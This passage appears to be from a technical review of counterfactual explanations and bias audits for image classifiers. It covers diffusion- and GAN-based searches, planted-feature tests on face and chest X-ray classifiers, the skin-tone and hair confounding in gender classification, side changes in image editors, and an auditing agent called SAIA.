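3. The algorithm computes how a small change to each of the 128 numbers would change $f$'s output, and moves the code towards the wanted label. Penalties keep the picture close to the original and limit how much of the code changes.
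4. It repeats the second and third steps until $f$ gives the wanted output. In over 90% of cases, 20 rounds are enough.

More recent methods use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. These methods add some noise to the photograph, which erases detail, and the diffusion model then removes it while the classifier's gradient steers each step. Ordinary classifiers work badly on noisy pictures, so the methods differ mainly in how they get a usable gradient. DiME, from *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), estimates the finished, noise-free picture at every step and runs the classifier on that estimate. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, this takes about 1,800 steps per counterfactual. Another method, ACE, attacks the classifier much as an adversarial search does, but passes the picture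 through the diffusion model before it reaches the classifier. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes this as turning adversarial noise into meaningful changes. ACE then keeps the regions that changed most and restores the rest from the original photograph.

### What the generator lets through

With a generator in front, the search no longer follows the classifier's gradient alone. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is

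$$\nabla_z f(g(z)) = J_g(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_x f,$$

where the matrix $J_g$ records how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. If the generator can't easily produce some change, the gradient for that change is close to zero however strongly $f$ would respond.

Suppose a classifier's score is $2a+b$, where $a$ is the whiteness of a shirt collar and $b$ is the width of a smile. The generator's code has two numbers. Raising the first by 1 whitens the collar by only 0.1, because few of the generator's training images had white collars. Raising the second by 1 widens the smile by 1. The smallest change to the code that raises the score by 1 is about $(0.19, 0.96)$. It whitens the collar by 0.02 and widens the smile by 0.96, so the smile accounts for 96% of the change in the score. If the search could change $a$ and $b$ directly, the smallest change would be $(0.4, 0.2)$, and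 the collar would account for 80%. The classifier is twice as sensitive to collars as to smiles in both cases, but the generated image mainly shows a wider smile.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested this effect incidentally while studying what they call trivial explanations, such as adding a smile to make a smile detector report a smile. They counted an explanation as non-trivial if it flipped the classifier's output but not that of an "oracle", a second classifier built on a large face-recognition network. For a classifier of youth, an older search method called xGEM+ gave non-trivial explanations 18.6% of the time. When they replaced only its generator with the kind that DiVE uses, which is meant to give each number in the code a separate meaning, the figure rose to 34.6%. An investigator's idea of what the classifier responds to would therefore have depended on the generator.

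However, when 20 people looked at counterfactuals from DiVE and its variants, their answers correlated only weakly with the oracle's (0.17 to 0.25). The methods also differed much less when people judged them, with 38% to 42% of the counterfactuals rated non-trivial.

### A smile classifier that had learned gender

Researchers can test whether a search reveals the features a classifier uses only if they already know those features. Rodríguez and colleagues trained one smile classifier on celebrity photographs selected so that the men smiled and the women didn't, and another on photographs without this bias. They used three search methods to find faces with the opposite label. The confounding score is the share of these counterfactuals in which the person's gender also changed, according to the oracle. An earlier method, Progressive Exaggeration, was tested with the same set-up.

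| | Biased, to smiling | Biased, to not smiling | Unbiased, to smiling | Unbiased, to not smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| xGEM+ | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| DiVE | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| "Ground truth" | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Every method changed gender more often for the biased classifier, so the searches picked up the planted bias, though some showed it more clearly than others. Of the smiling faces that DiVE made for the biased classifier, 89% were men, compared with 42% for the unbiased one. For Progressive Exaggeration the figures were 52% and 48%, and an investigator who looked only at those pictures could easily have missed the bias. The same method showed the bias plainly in edits from smiling to not smiling.

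The searches also changed gender in 7% to 15% of the counterfactuals for the unbiased classifier, which hardly uses gender. These are probably side changes, but they would look like evidence of bias to anyone without a second classifier for comparison.

The last row of the table is a questionable standard. Earlier graders treated a higher score for the biased classifier as better. Rodríguez and colleagues rightly objected that a classifier may not have learned the planted bias completely, so they graded each method by how close its score came to the classifier's measured bias, which they defined as the gap between its accuracy on men and on women. But a gap of 0.75 doesn't imply that 75% of counterfactuals should change gender, because a wider smile alone may change the classifier's prediction for many faces. Comparing the biased and unbiased classifiers gives better evidence, since it doesn't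 require the accuracy gap and the share of gender changes to be on the same scale.

### A black dot on chest X-rays

Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, planted a simpler feature. They took chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection of over 200,000, and trained a classifier to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In 90% of the images of sick patients and 10% of the images of healthy ones, they drew a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels in the centre. The classifier's accuracy on new images shows that it had learned to look for the dot:

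| | With dot | Without dot |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 97% | 2.2% |
| Healthy patients | 8% | 100% |

An ordinary diffusion search gave the right explanation. To make a healthy patient look sick to the classifier, it mostly just added a dot.

Fathi and colleagues treat this as a fault to correct, because they want the pictures to show the disease. DeCoDEx adds a second network, a detector trained to recognise the dot, and penalises the search for changing the detector's output. A score for how much the dot changed fell from 0.739 to 0.058. The edits moved to the lower corners of the lungs, where fluid collects, and every edit flipped the classifier's label.

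The second set of pictures is misleading as an explanation of this classifier, because a doctor who saw them would conclude that it relies on the lungs. The accuracy figures also cast doubt on whether the redrawn lungs caused the flips. The classifier labels real healthy patients as sick 92% of the time if their X-ray has a dot, so healthy lungs beside a dot are usually not enough for the label "healthy". Yet DeCoDEx flipped the label every time while almost always leaving the dot unchanged. Either the generated lungs affected the classifier more strongly than real healthy lungs do, or something else in the pictures flipped the label. Fathi and colleagues mention that the method makes minor changes throughout the image, and these seem the likelier cause.

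Adding 200 of these pictures to the training data and retraining the classifier raised its accuracy on healthy patients with a dot from 8% to 53%, and on sick patients without one from 2.2% to 12%. Adding pictures from the ordinary search instead raised the first figure only to 17% and lowered the second to zero. These results are a good reason to use DeCoDEx to repair a classifier, but they aren't evidence about what the original classifier used.

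They also tested real artefacts, the tubes and other support devices that often appear in X-rays of sick patients. The classifier relied on these much less, detecting 93% of effusions with a device present and 75% without. The detector was also less accurate, at 79% to 92% depending on the patient group, so its mistakes could determine which changes the search was free to make.

### Flips that nobody can see

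A generator is supposed to prevent adversarial examples, but it doesn't always. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested four diffusion-based methods: ACE, DiME, a faster version of DiME (FastDiME), and their own "smooth counterfactual explorer" (SCE). They added a small copyright tag to the corner of celebrity photographs so that it correlated with smiling. They also used microscope slides of tissue in which all the cancerous samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

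To identify adversarial flips, they trained a copy of the classifier, from different starting weights, to imitate the original. A flip that depends on a quirk of the original's weights should fail on the copy. The table gives the percentage of successful flips that also worked on the copy.

| | Smile | Smile with planted tag | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 98.0 | 55.9 | 29.2 |
| DiME | 91.0 | 12.4 | 44.6 |
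| FastDiME | 78.0 | 14.8 | 60.0 |
| SCE | 92.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

All four methods did fairly well on ordinary smiles, the standard task in this field. With the planted tag, DiME flipped the label for 88.5% of the photographs, but only about one flip in eight also worked on the copy. Bender and colleagues observe that ACE's counterfactuals, too, are often hard to tell from the originals. The generator had not kept noise out of the edits, and a reader of such an explanation would learn nothing about the tag.

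An edit that flips the original classifier's output but not the copy's still shows how the original behaves. An auditor approving one particular model might care about its quirks, even if another training run would produce different ones. Testing the edit on the copy is more useful for deciding whether a picture shows a general pattern, such as reliance on a tag, that a person could recognise in other photographs.

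Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, repeated the comparison with new classifiers and counted the share of all attempts that flipped the output of both the original classifier and a copy. For a classifier of blond hair, that share was 26.5% for ACE, 20% for DiME, 12% for FastDiME and 92% for SCE. On a synthetic task with a bright or dark square on a background, SCE reached 36%. In the 2025 study, it had flipped the original classifier's output on every picture of this kind, and 96% of those flips had also worked on the copy. The classifiers and their training differed between the studies, so a method's good score on one classifier is weak evidence that it will work on another.

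A search that stops as soon as the label flips also tends to stop before a person would recognise the new class in the image. Cao and colleagues describe a handwritten digit that the classifier labels a 6 although it lacks the features of a real 6. Their method continues past the classifier's boundary towards the true boundary between the digits. The resulting pictures are easier to recognise and make good training data. But the classifier didn't need the changes made after the label flipped, so including them makes the pictures weaker evidence about the classifier, though stronger evidence about the digits.

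### The case for searching without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, develop the objection that generated counterfactuals use one black box to explain another. They argue that when a generated scan changes a tumour detector's output, it is difficult to tell whether the visible changes come from the detector's decision boundary, what the generator has learned about how scans look, or accidents of the search. They also reject realism as a goal for audits, because if a small change that looks nothing like a tumour makes the detector report one, the auditor should see it.

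Their alternative uses only the classifier and existing images. They first run a tool called ReX on every training image that the classifier labels as diseased. ReX divides the image into four parts, covers different combinations of them, and records which combinations keep the label. It then subdivides the important parts and repeats this until it has a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the label "diseased" when everything else is covered. A larger "complete" set must also be necessary, meaning that covering it changes the label.

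To explain a scan that the classifier labels healthy, the algorithm finds the most similar diseased scan and looks up that scan's set of pixel brightness values. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan and moves each pixel inside it, step by step, towards the nearest of those values. If the label doesn't flip, it tries a larger rectangle. Finally, it smooths the edges. A doctor can also choose where the rectangle goes, for instance over a tumour that the classifier missed.

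Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. They counted a success only if the label flipped and the new image stayed within limits on two measures of difference from the original, LPIPS for perceived difference and another for structural difference. With complete pixel sets, the method succeeded on 85% of the brain scans at limits of 0.25 and 0.2, and on 67% of the skin images at limits of 0.48 and 0.21. It succeeded more often than a GAN and a diffusion model at these tight limits. At looser limits on the skin images, both generators succeeded more often than the method, and so did pasting in the pixel set from the similar diseased image.

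Kelly and colleagues found that the GAN's counterfactuals resembled one another much more than the original images did, which suggests that the GAN made nearly the same change to every patient's image. This result directly supports the objection to generators. They add that a shortcut in the classifier may have increased the similarity.

Their own method, ReX, also depends on a choice made outside the classifier, because it covers pixels with a baseline value, usually zero. Its results are therefore open to the missingness bias that affects removal experiments. Black matches the empty background of a brain scan, but on a photograph of skin a black patch could resemble a dark lesion. The pixel set that ReX finds may partly reflect how the classifier responds to black patches.

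The algorithm also sorts the pixel set's brightness values and discards their arrangement, which weakens Kelly and colleagues' claim that every change is traceable to evidence the classifier used. Those pixels may have looked like a tumour because of their shape and texture, but the algorithm produces a patch that retains only their brightness values. If the patch flips the label, the classifier responds to that patch. This is a valid finding about a fixed model, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses the same evidence in patients with real tumours.

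A small distance from the original doesn't show that an explanation is right either, since an adversarial example would beat every method in the comparison on this criterion. Kelly and colleagues didn't plant a feature in either classifier, so the correct explanations are unknown. Their results show that an auditor can flip these labels with small, local edits and no generator, which makes the method useful as an independent check on a generator's results.

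### Robust helpers, agreement and region limits

Some researchers have kept the generator but tried to give the classifier more control over the result, or at least to keep adversarial noise out by other means. One approach uses a robust classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, because its gradients tend to point to changes that people can recognise. DVCE, a diffusion method from 2022, compares the gradient of the classifier under test with that of a robust classifier. If the two point in very different directions, DVCE turns the tested classifier's gradient towards the robust one's.

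In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Schrodi, Farid and colleagues tested DVCE by removing the classifier under test and guiding the edits with the robust helper classifier alone. The pictures looked much the same, so the features in them could have come from the helper. Another method in the study was guided only by a robust classifier, yet its pictures flipped the ordinary classifier's label 83.8% of the time. Most bird classifiers will label a convincing picture of a goldfinch "goldfinch", whatever features they use, so a high flip rate is poor evidence that an explanation came from the classifier it is supposed to explain.

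Schrodi and colleagues instead propose filtering the classifier's gradient by its agreement with the diffusion model's own direction for making a picture look more like, say, a goldfinch. For each small patch, their method measures the angle between the two and sets the classifier's gradient to zero where the angle is too large. Unlike DVCE, this filter can't add the helper's features to the classifier's gradient. It made the pictures more realistic, but the flip rate fell from 98.4% to 83.1%, presumably because the classifier responded to some of the discarded gradients.

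The filter can hide the feature an auditor is looking for. If a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, the diffusion model probably won't associate the watermark with horses, and the filter will remove it. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal, and suggest generating several counterfactuals from different random starts, since one may show what another leaves out. This helps when the filter removes a feature from only some of the counterfactuals, but a feature that the diffusion model never associates with the class would disappear from all of them.

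Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, also object that robust helpers can obscure the contribution of the classifier under test. They instead limit where the search can edit the picture. A heat map of the classifier's internal activity marks the part that matters most for the current label, and the method sets the gradient to zero everywhere else.

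Luu and colleagues prove that the search can still make progress. If $u$ is the full gradient and $v$ the part inside the region, then $u\cdot v=\|v\|^2$, so the angle $\theta$ between them satisfies

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|v\|}{\|u\|}.$$

As long as some of the gradient lies inside the region, the angle is below 90° and a small enough step along $v$ still moves the output towards the wanted label, so the search can succeed in the wrong region. If a quarter of the gradient's squared length is inside, the angle is 60° and the search makes progress, although three quarters of the classifier's sensitivity, measured the same way, lies outside. Limiting the region prevents distracting changes to the background, but it relies on the heat map having found the right place. If the heat map is wrong, the limit can hide a classifier's use of the background, which is one of the things an auditor most wants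 to discover.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* avoids the mismatch between classifier and generator by building the classifier into the diffusion model. This doesn't help an auditor who has to examine an existing classifier.

### A smoother classifier and more than one answer

Bender and colleagues accept that earlier methods gave too much weight to realism and small changes. They argue that a crude picture that correctly reveals the classifier's features is worth more than a beautiful one that doesn't. Following older work on expert systems, they require an explanation to be faithful to the model, understandable, and sufficient for someone to act on.

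To keep the edit faithful to the classifier, SCE trains a smoother imitation of the classifier and follows the imitation's gradient, which has fewer of the small irregularities that adversarial examples exploit. It stops only when the original classifier's label flips. To make the edit easy to understand, SCE restores most of the original picture after every step. To give the user enough to act on, it forbids the second counterfactual from repeating the changes of the first. For the blond-hair classifier, SCE could flip the label by changing either the hair colour or how male or female the face looked, so a single counterfactual might have shown only the hair.

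They removed these parts one at a time on the task with the square. Without the diffusion model, the share of flips that also worked on a copy fell from 96% to 41%. Without the smoother imitation, the search flipped only 2% of the pictures. The generator therefore keeps out a good deal of adversarial noise, but in this test the search depended even more on the imitation, which was trained on the classifier's own outputs. The imitation may smooth away a narrow sensitivity that the real classifier has. Since the test for adversarial flips also uses an imitation, it may favour a method that searches with one.

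A second test depends less on imitations. A simulated user who knows the right answers inspects each counterfactual. If the classifier's prediction flipped although the relevant feature didn't change, the user adds the picture to the training data with its original label. The researchers then retrain the classifier and measure what share of its errors disappears. For the smile classifier with the planted tag, retraining on SCE's pictures removed 69.6% of the errors, compared with 37.8% for ACE's and 3.0% for DiME's. On the tissue slides, SCE removed only 22.0%, and DiME made the classifier slightly worse. These results are fairly strong evidence that SCE's pictures contain information about the planted feature that the others lack, though a real user wouldn't always know the right answers.

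Bender and Morik gave up the classifier's gradient for the sake of speed. Their method takes a fixed list of directions from a large pretrained image model, such as one for hair colour, and moves the picture along each until a simple imitation of the classifier changes its answer. If $z$ is the picture's code, $w$ the weights of the imitation and $v_k$ a direction, the change is

$$\delta=-\frac{2\,w^{\top}z}{w^{\top}v_k}\,v_k.$$

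This formula gives a change that flips the label for every direction to which the imitation is at all sensitive. If $w^{\top}v_k$ is tiny, the change is very large. So a user learns little from finding that some edit to hair colour flips the label, and has to compare how large the different edits must be to flip it.

A counterfactual can also suggest a hypothesis to test on real pictures. Schrodi and colleagues looked at images of bald eagles that a ResNet-50 had mistaken for kites, and their method corrected the label by giving the birds white heads and tails. Young bald eagles don't have these yet, so the researchers collected photographs of them from the internet, and the classifier got 88% wrong. For painted wooden spoons, which it confused with maracas, the figure was 74%. No generator made these photographs, so editing can't explain the high error rates. But without matched photographs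 of adult eagles and plain spoons, the results don't isolate the cause.

They also used a second generator to test whether an age classifier relies on glasses, which its counterfactuals had added to make people look old. The second generator, InstructPix2Pix, edits pictures according to written instructions. Adding glasses to pictures of 50 young people shifted the classifier's output by 7.6% towards "old", and removing them from pictures of 50 old people shifted it by 8.7% towards "young". This supports the first finding only if InstructPix2Pix changes the glasses without also changing how old the face looks.

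## Audits of image classifiers with deliberately edited images

An investigator can pick an attribute in advance, such as skin tone, and measure how changing it affects the classifier's output or error rate, instead of searching for any change that flips the label.

Much of this work grew out of a dispute about software that labels faces as male or female. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems on portraits of members of parliament. According to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), they collected 1,270 images from Iceland, Finland, Sweden, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. The systems did worst on dark-skinned women. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) gives the accuracy gap for this group as 23.8% with Microsoft's system, 36.0% with Face++ and 33.1% with IBM's. But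 the women in these parliaments differ in more than skin tone, so we can't tell from the photographs alone what caused the errors.

### A thousand grids of eight faces

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, tested whether skin tone itself was responsible. They generated sets of faces that differed in skin tone, hair length and apparent gender but, ideally, in nothing else. They used StyleGAN2, a generator trained on photographs from Flickr that turns a code into a realistic face.

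To find out how to change one attribute, they generated 5,000 random faces and paid people to rate each one for gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake it looked. For each attribute $j$ they fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the code. The model's weights form a vector $n_j$, which is the direction in which moving the code raises the predicted rating fastest. They did not use an existing classifier for the ratings because its biases would have affected these directions.

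However, the directions overlap. Suppose the code has only two numbers, the vector for looking female is $(1, 0)$, and the vector for hair length is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Moving one unit along the hair vector raises the hair score by 1 but also raises the female score by 0.6. In the real generator, too, faces looked more masculine when their hair got shorter.

The remedy is to make the directions orthogonal, or perpendicular, to the other attributes' vectors. In the example, we subtract the part of the hair vector that lies along the gender vector, which leaves $(0, 0.8)$. Moving the code by $(0, 1.25)$ then raises the hair score by 1 and leaves the female score alone. With more attributes, the researchers chose each direction $v_j$ so that

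$$v_j \cdot n_k = 0 \quad\text{for every other attribute } k.$$

After this step, shortening the hair no longer made the example faces look more masculine. The skin-tone edits hardly changed, because the skin-tone direction was already nearly perpendicular to the others.

The researchers started each grid with a random face, which they moved to a neutral point for all three attributes. From it they made eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. They made 1,000 grids and had people rate all 8,000 faces. The whole study used 13,000 faces. With five ratings per attribute for each face, it needed 520,000 ratings, which cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each.

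The researchers needed ratings of the finished grids because edits sometimes failed. In one grid, people saw a man where the generator was supposed to show a woman. The researchers therefore counted a classifier as wrong when it disagreed with the raters. They also dropped faces that looked fake, fell between the categories, or belonged to children or teenagers, which left 5,335.

They tested two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a collection designed to be more balanced. On the parliamentarians' photographs, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the generated faces, both made more errors on women than on men, particularly on women with short hair, but changing skin tone had no consistent effect on the errors.

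To separate the attributes further, the researchers used a regression. In its simplest form, the error $e^i$ on face $i$ is

$$e^i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x^i_j + \epsilon^i,$$

where $x^i_j$ is 1 if raters saw attribute $j$ in the face and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon^i$ is noise. The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how much attribute $j$ changes the error when the other rated attributes stay the same. They used the logistic version, in which $\beta_j$ is a change in the log odds of an error, with 17 such variables. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had clear effects, while the effect of skin tone was negligible.

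### Why the photographs and the edited faces disagree

Balakrishnan and colleagues think hair length explains most of the conflict. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the photographs of parliamentarians have short hair. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women wrong, whatever their skin tone. If 80% of the dark-skinned women and 10% of the light-skinned women have short hair, the error rate is 17% for dark-skinned women and 6.5% for light-skinned women, even though the classifier doesn't use skin tone.

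The two explanations imply different fixes. An engineer who relied on the photographs would add more dark-skinned women to the training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead recommend adding long-haired men and short-haired women of all races, along with more children and teenagers.

An earlier experiment supports half of their explanation. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, recoloured the skin in real photographs without a generative model, and found that skin type did not cause the accuracy gap. Recolouring and StyleGAN2 have different faults, so the two matching results are better evidence than either alone. But Muthukumar and colleagues also cropped the photographs to exclude the hair, and concluded that hair length was not the cause either. This doesn't refute the hair explanation, because a cropped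 face is an unusual input and they tested a different classifier, but it makes the cause of the original gap less certain than the grid study suggests.

When the generator gave a man longer hair, it often added an unintended beard. The researchers think this is probably why longer hair did not raise the error rate for men, since a beard makes a face easy to classify as male. People had rated the facial hair in the images, so the regression could at least partly correct for it.

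A more serious problem is that the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. The researchers noticed this only after collecting the ratings, which didn't cover earrings, so the regression couldn't adjust for them. If earrings make a classifier more likely to label a face as a woman, they will make dark-skinned women easier to classify and could cancel out a real effect of dark skin. Nobody measured how much the earrings affected these classifiers, so the negligible effect found for dark skin could be partly an artefact.

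StyleGAN2 also tended to produce white-looking faces because its training photographs are mostly of white people. The researchers could steer it towards darker skin, but they acknowledge that they couldn't tell which kinds of face it can't produce. A darkened face from this generator may not resemble the women in the Rwandan or Senegalese parliament in other respects.

On balance, the evidence suggests that skin tone has a small direct effect on these research classifiers, mainly because recolouring real photographs gave the same result. Still, dark-skinned women in the photograph collection did receive more wrong labels, and that should matter to anyone deciding whether to use a system on similar people, whatever the cause.

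Two members of the team later tried a method that tests models on real photographs and uses a generator only to help select them. Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona (2021), in *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding*, found the StyleGAN2 code that best reproduces each of 30,000 celebrity photographs. They then paired photographs of men and women whose codes were close and whose faces a face-recognition network also rated as similar. In the 1,000 images they selected, men and women were much more alike in age, race and smiling.

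They used these pairs to test face-recognition systems, which decide whether two pictures show the same person. All the systems did worse on women than on men before matching, and the gap grew after matching. So correlations in a set of photographs can hide a bias as well as create one. But matching can only use people in the collection. Makeup remained unbalanced, probably because the collection has very few men who wear it, so makeup could still account for some of the gap.

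### How a correlation in the training data enters an edit

A generator learns to make pictures that, taken together, resemble its training data. Suppose 60% of the women in the training data wear earrings and 5% of the men do. A well-trained generator will put earrings on about 60% of the women it draws. Using it to turn pictures of men into pictures of typical women will therefore add earrings to about 55 in every 100 faces. An ideal edit would leave each person's ears as they were, but the training doesn't reward the generator for doing that.

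The same correlation can enter when an investigator looks for a direction in the code. The direction that best separates women from men may include anything that women have more often, such as earrings. Making the directions orthogonal removes such correlations only for attributes that someone has rated, and only to the extent that a single straight direction describes each attribute. In photographs too, men with long hair tend to have beards. This link doesn't exist among women, so a single direction for facial hair, fitted to men and women together, could easily miss it. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention the training data as a likely source of the beards but don't rule out their own algorithm.

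Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, offer a way to measure how strong such a link is. For two attributes $Z_i$ and $Z_j$, they compare how common $Z_i$ is when somebody observes $Z_j$ with how common it is when somebody sets $Z_j$:

$$I(Z_j \to Z_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(Z_i \mid Z_j)}{p(Z_i \mid do(Z_j))}\right].$$

They assume that neither attribute causes the other, so setting one leaves the other at its overall rate, $p(Z_i \mid do(Z_j)) = p(Z_i)$. Adding the two directions then gives twice the mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If two attributes are each present in half of the pictures and agree in 95% of them, their mutual information is 0.71 bits, out of a maximum of 1. An investigator can calculate the mutual information from the labels before training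 a generator.

They also trained generators on deliberately confounded data. In one collection of handwritten digits, each digit had its own colour about 95% of the time, the digits 0 to 4 were always thin, and 5 to 9 were always thick. Another collection added coloured backgrounds, and a third used textures instead of colours. They added each generator's pictures to the training data, trained a classifier to read the digits, and tested it on digits without these correlations. If a generator could separate colour from digit, its pictures should have helped the classifier on this test.

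| Pictures added to the training data | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 43.3% | 28.3% |
| Conditional GAN | 41.9% | 30.7% | 17.5% |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | 49.6% | 42.0% | 34.2% |
| CONIC | 65.6% | 92.4% | 77.7% |

The conditional GAN, which generates an image to match requested labels, lowered the classifier's accuracy in all three cases. We would expect this if the GAN reproduced the correlations, though poor image quality could also lower accuracy. Reddy and colleagues did not count side changes directly.

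CONIC, their own method, learns from the exceptions in the data. To learn how to make a digit red, for example, it compares the few 7s that are not red with the many that are. Since both groups contain only 7s, the main difference between them is colour. It then applies the change to other digits. Two other networks penalise edits that leave the colour unchanged or change the digit.

The same approach had a smaller effect on faces. Only about 4% of the men in CelebA are blond. A hair-colour classifier recognised 70.6% of the blond men in the test set after ordinary training, 71.0% after training with the conditional GAN's images and 79.6% after training with CONIC's. These results suggest that a generator can partly overcome a strong correlation if the data contain exceptions and labels for both attributes.

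### Generators built on a causal graph

Under the looser of the two definitions of a concept effect, the consequences of a change count as part of its effect, so making a person in a photograph older may also turn their hair grey. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, built a generator that takes this into account. The investigator supplies a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which others, and the method, ImageCFGen, works in three steps:

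1. An encoder turns the photograph and its labels into a code for everything the labels don't cover.
2. The investigator changes a label, and equations learned from the data update every attribute that depends on it.
3. The generator draws a picture from the old code and the new labels.

The output is an estimated structural counterfactual, meaning a counterfactual computed from a causal model of how the picture arises.

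Dash and colleagues used their generator to audit a classifier trained on CelebA to label faces as attractive or not. They measured bias as the share of pictures whose label an edit changed from "not attractive" to "attractive", minus the share whose label it changed the other way. Giving people black hair produced a bias of 0.018, while giving them black hair and pale skin produced 0.158, so most of the effect came with the change to pale skin. As in the experiment with coloured bars, the generator produced both the edited picture and the reconstruction of the original in each pair.

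As a control, they also brightened whole photographs. This changed 19% of the labels, but almost equally in both directions, for a bias of −0.001, so the effect of the pale-skin edits doesn't come from overall brightness alone. However, the causal graph controls only the labels, and the generator still learns from CelebA what "pale skin" looks like. If pale people in those photographs wear more makeup, the generator may add makeup when it lightens the skin. The researchers asked people to compare the edited pictures with the reconstructions, but this tested how realistic the pictures were, not whether only the skin had changed. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs an accurate causal graph and can fail in unknown ways, and describe it as an early prototype unsuitable for deployment.

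### Side changes in current editors

Today's image editors follow written instructions and produce much better pictures than the generators of 2020, but they still make changes that nobody asked for. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) tested several editors, including Qwen-Edit, Step1X-Edit and FLUX.2-dev, on portraits of people from different groups. Depending on the editor, 62% to 71% of the edited portraits had lighter skin than the originals. The share was 72–75% for Indian and Black portraits, 54% for East Asian ones and 44% for white ones. The apparent race changed in up to 14% of edits to Indian portraits, compared with 1% for white ones.

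An audit could find a racial bias that doesn't exist if the image editor changes skin tone when it adds glasses. Suppose a classifier ignores glasses but raises its output by 0.10 whenever skin gets lighter. If adding glasses also lightens the skin in 73% of portraits of Black people and 44% of portraits of white people, the measured effect of glasses will average 0.073 for Black people and 0.044 for white people. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier responds to glasses, and that it does so more strongly for Black people.

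Side changes also build up when an editor works on its own output. *ACEdit* (2026) reports a test in which editors made ten successive changes to a picture. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means the fewest unrequested changes, the final pictures scored 3.03 for an ordinary editor and 3.85 for the best method tested. An auditor who needs several versions of a face can avoid this buildup by making each one from the original photograph.

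An editor that changes nothing would get a good preservation score, so an audit also needs to check whether the editor made the requested change. In *Evaluating Image Editing with LLMs* (2026), people rated how well editors followed the instruction and preserved the rest of the picture. Preservation was fairly similar across editors, but instruction-following varied much more. One editor, CDS, preserved pictures well but was relatively poor at making the requested change. An audit using such an editor would tend to underestimate a classifier's biases.

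*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) introduces SEAM-Bench, a benchmark with 316 edits that should each change a single attribute, such as a colour, a material or an action. It also measures damage to other attributes separately for the edits that succeeded. Another 192 edits go towards or away from a stereotype, to test whether editors succeed more often in one direction. If an editor adds a stereotypical feature more reliably than it removes one, the effect measured in an audit would depend on the direction of the edit.

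Auditors can also restrict what the editor changes. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), the editor changed only the face in a real photograph, to make the person look like a member of one of ten race and gender groups. The researchers instructed it to keep the person's age the same and not to add or remove large objects. These restrictions protect the background but can leave a woman's face on a man's body. To check whether this mismatch affected the results, the researchers separately analysed pictures where the new face matched the body's gender and pictures where it didn't.

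### Agents that run their own image experiments

In recent work, a language model also plans the audit. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA writes code to generate images, edit them and run them through a classifier, then uses the results to propose which attributes the classifier may rely on. To test its conclusion, it generates ten new images that should score high and ten that should score low. If the scores of the two sets don't differ enough, it starts another round, up to a maximum of ten. Most runs stop after two to four rounds.

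Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with planted features. Each model combined an object detector with a second network that detected an attribute, and its score dropped if the attribute was missing. One model, for example, detected ties but gave a lower score unless a man was wearing the tie. Because the features were planted, the correct description of each model was known, and GPT-4 compared SAIA's descriptions and those from simpler methods with it. For the models with strong planted features, GPT-4 chose SAIA's descriptions in 59% to 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference.

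A second score measured how well a description predicted the model's output on newly generated images. This is weaker evidence, because those images can have the same unintended changes that misled the agent. If the generator draws mostly men when asked for office clothes, the description "relies on office clothes" will predict the scores of a classifier that actually relies on whether the person is a man.

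The researchers tested for generator bias using the tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man. Their image generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". They made this bias stronger or weaker by replacing "a person" in the agent's requests with "a man" or "a woman" in different proportions. SAIA found the right answer every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. If every picture shows a man, the agent can't learn from the scores that the classifier depends on gender until it thinks of asking for a woman. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single planted feature and doesn't show how SAIA would handle an unexpected side change such as the earrings.

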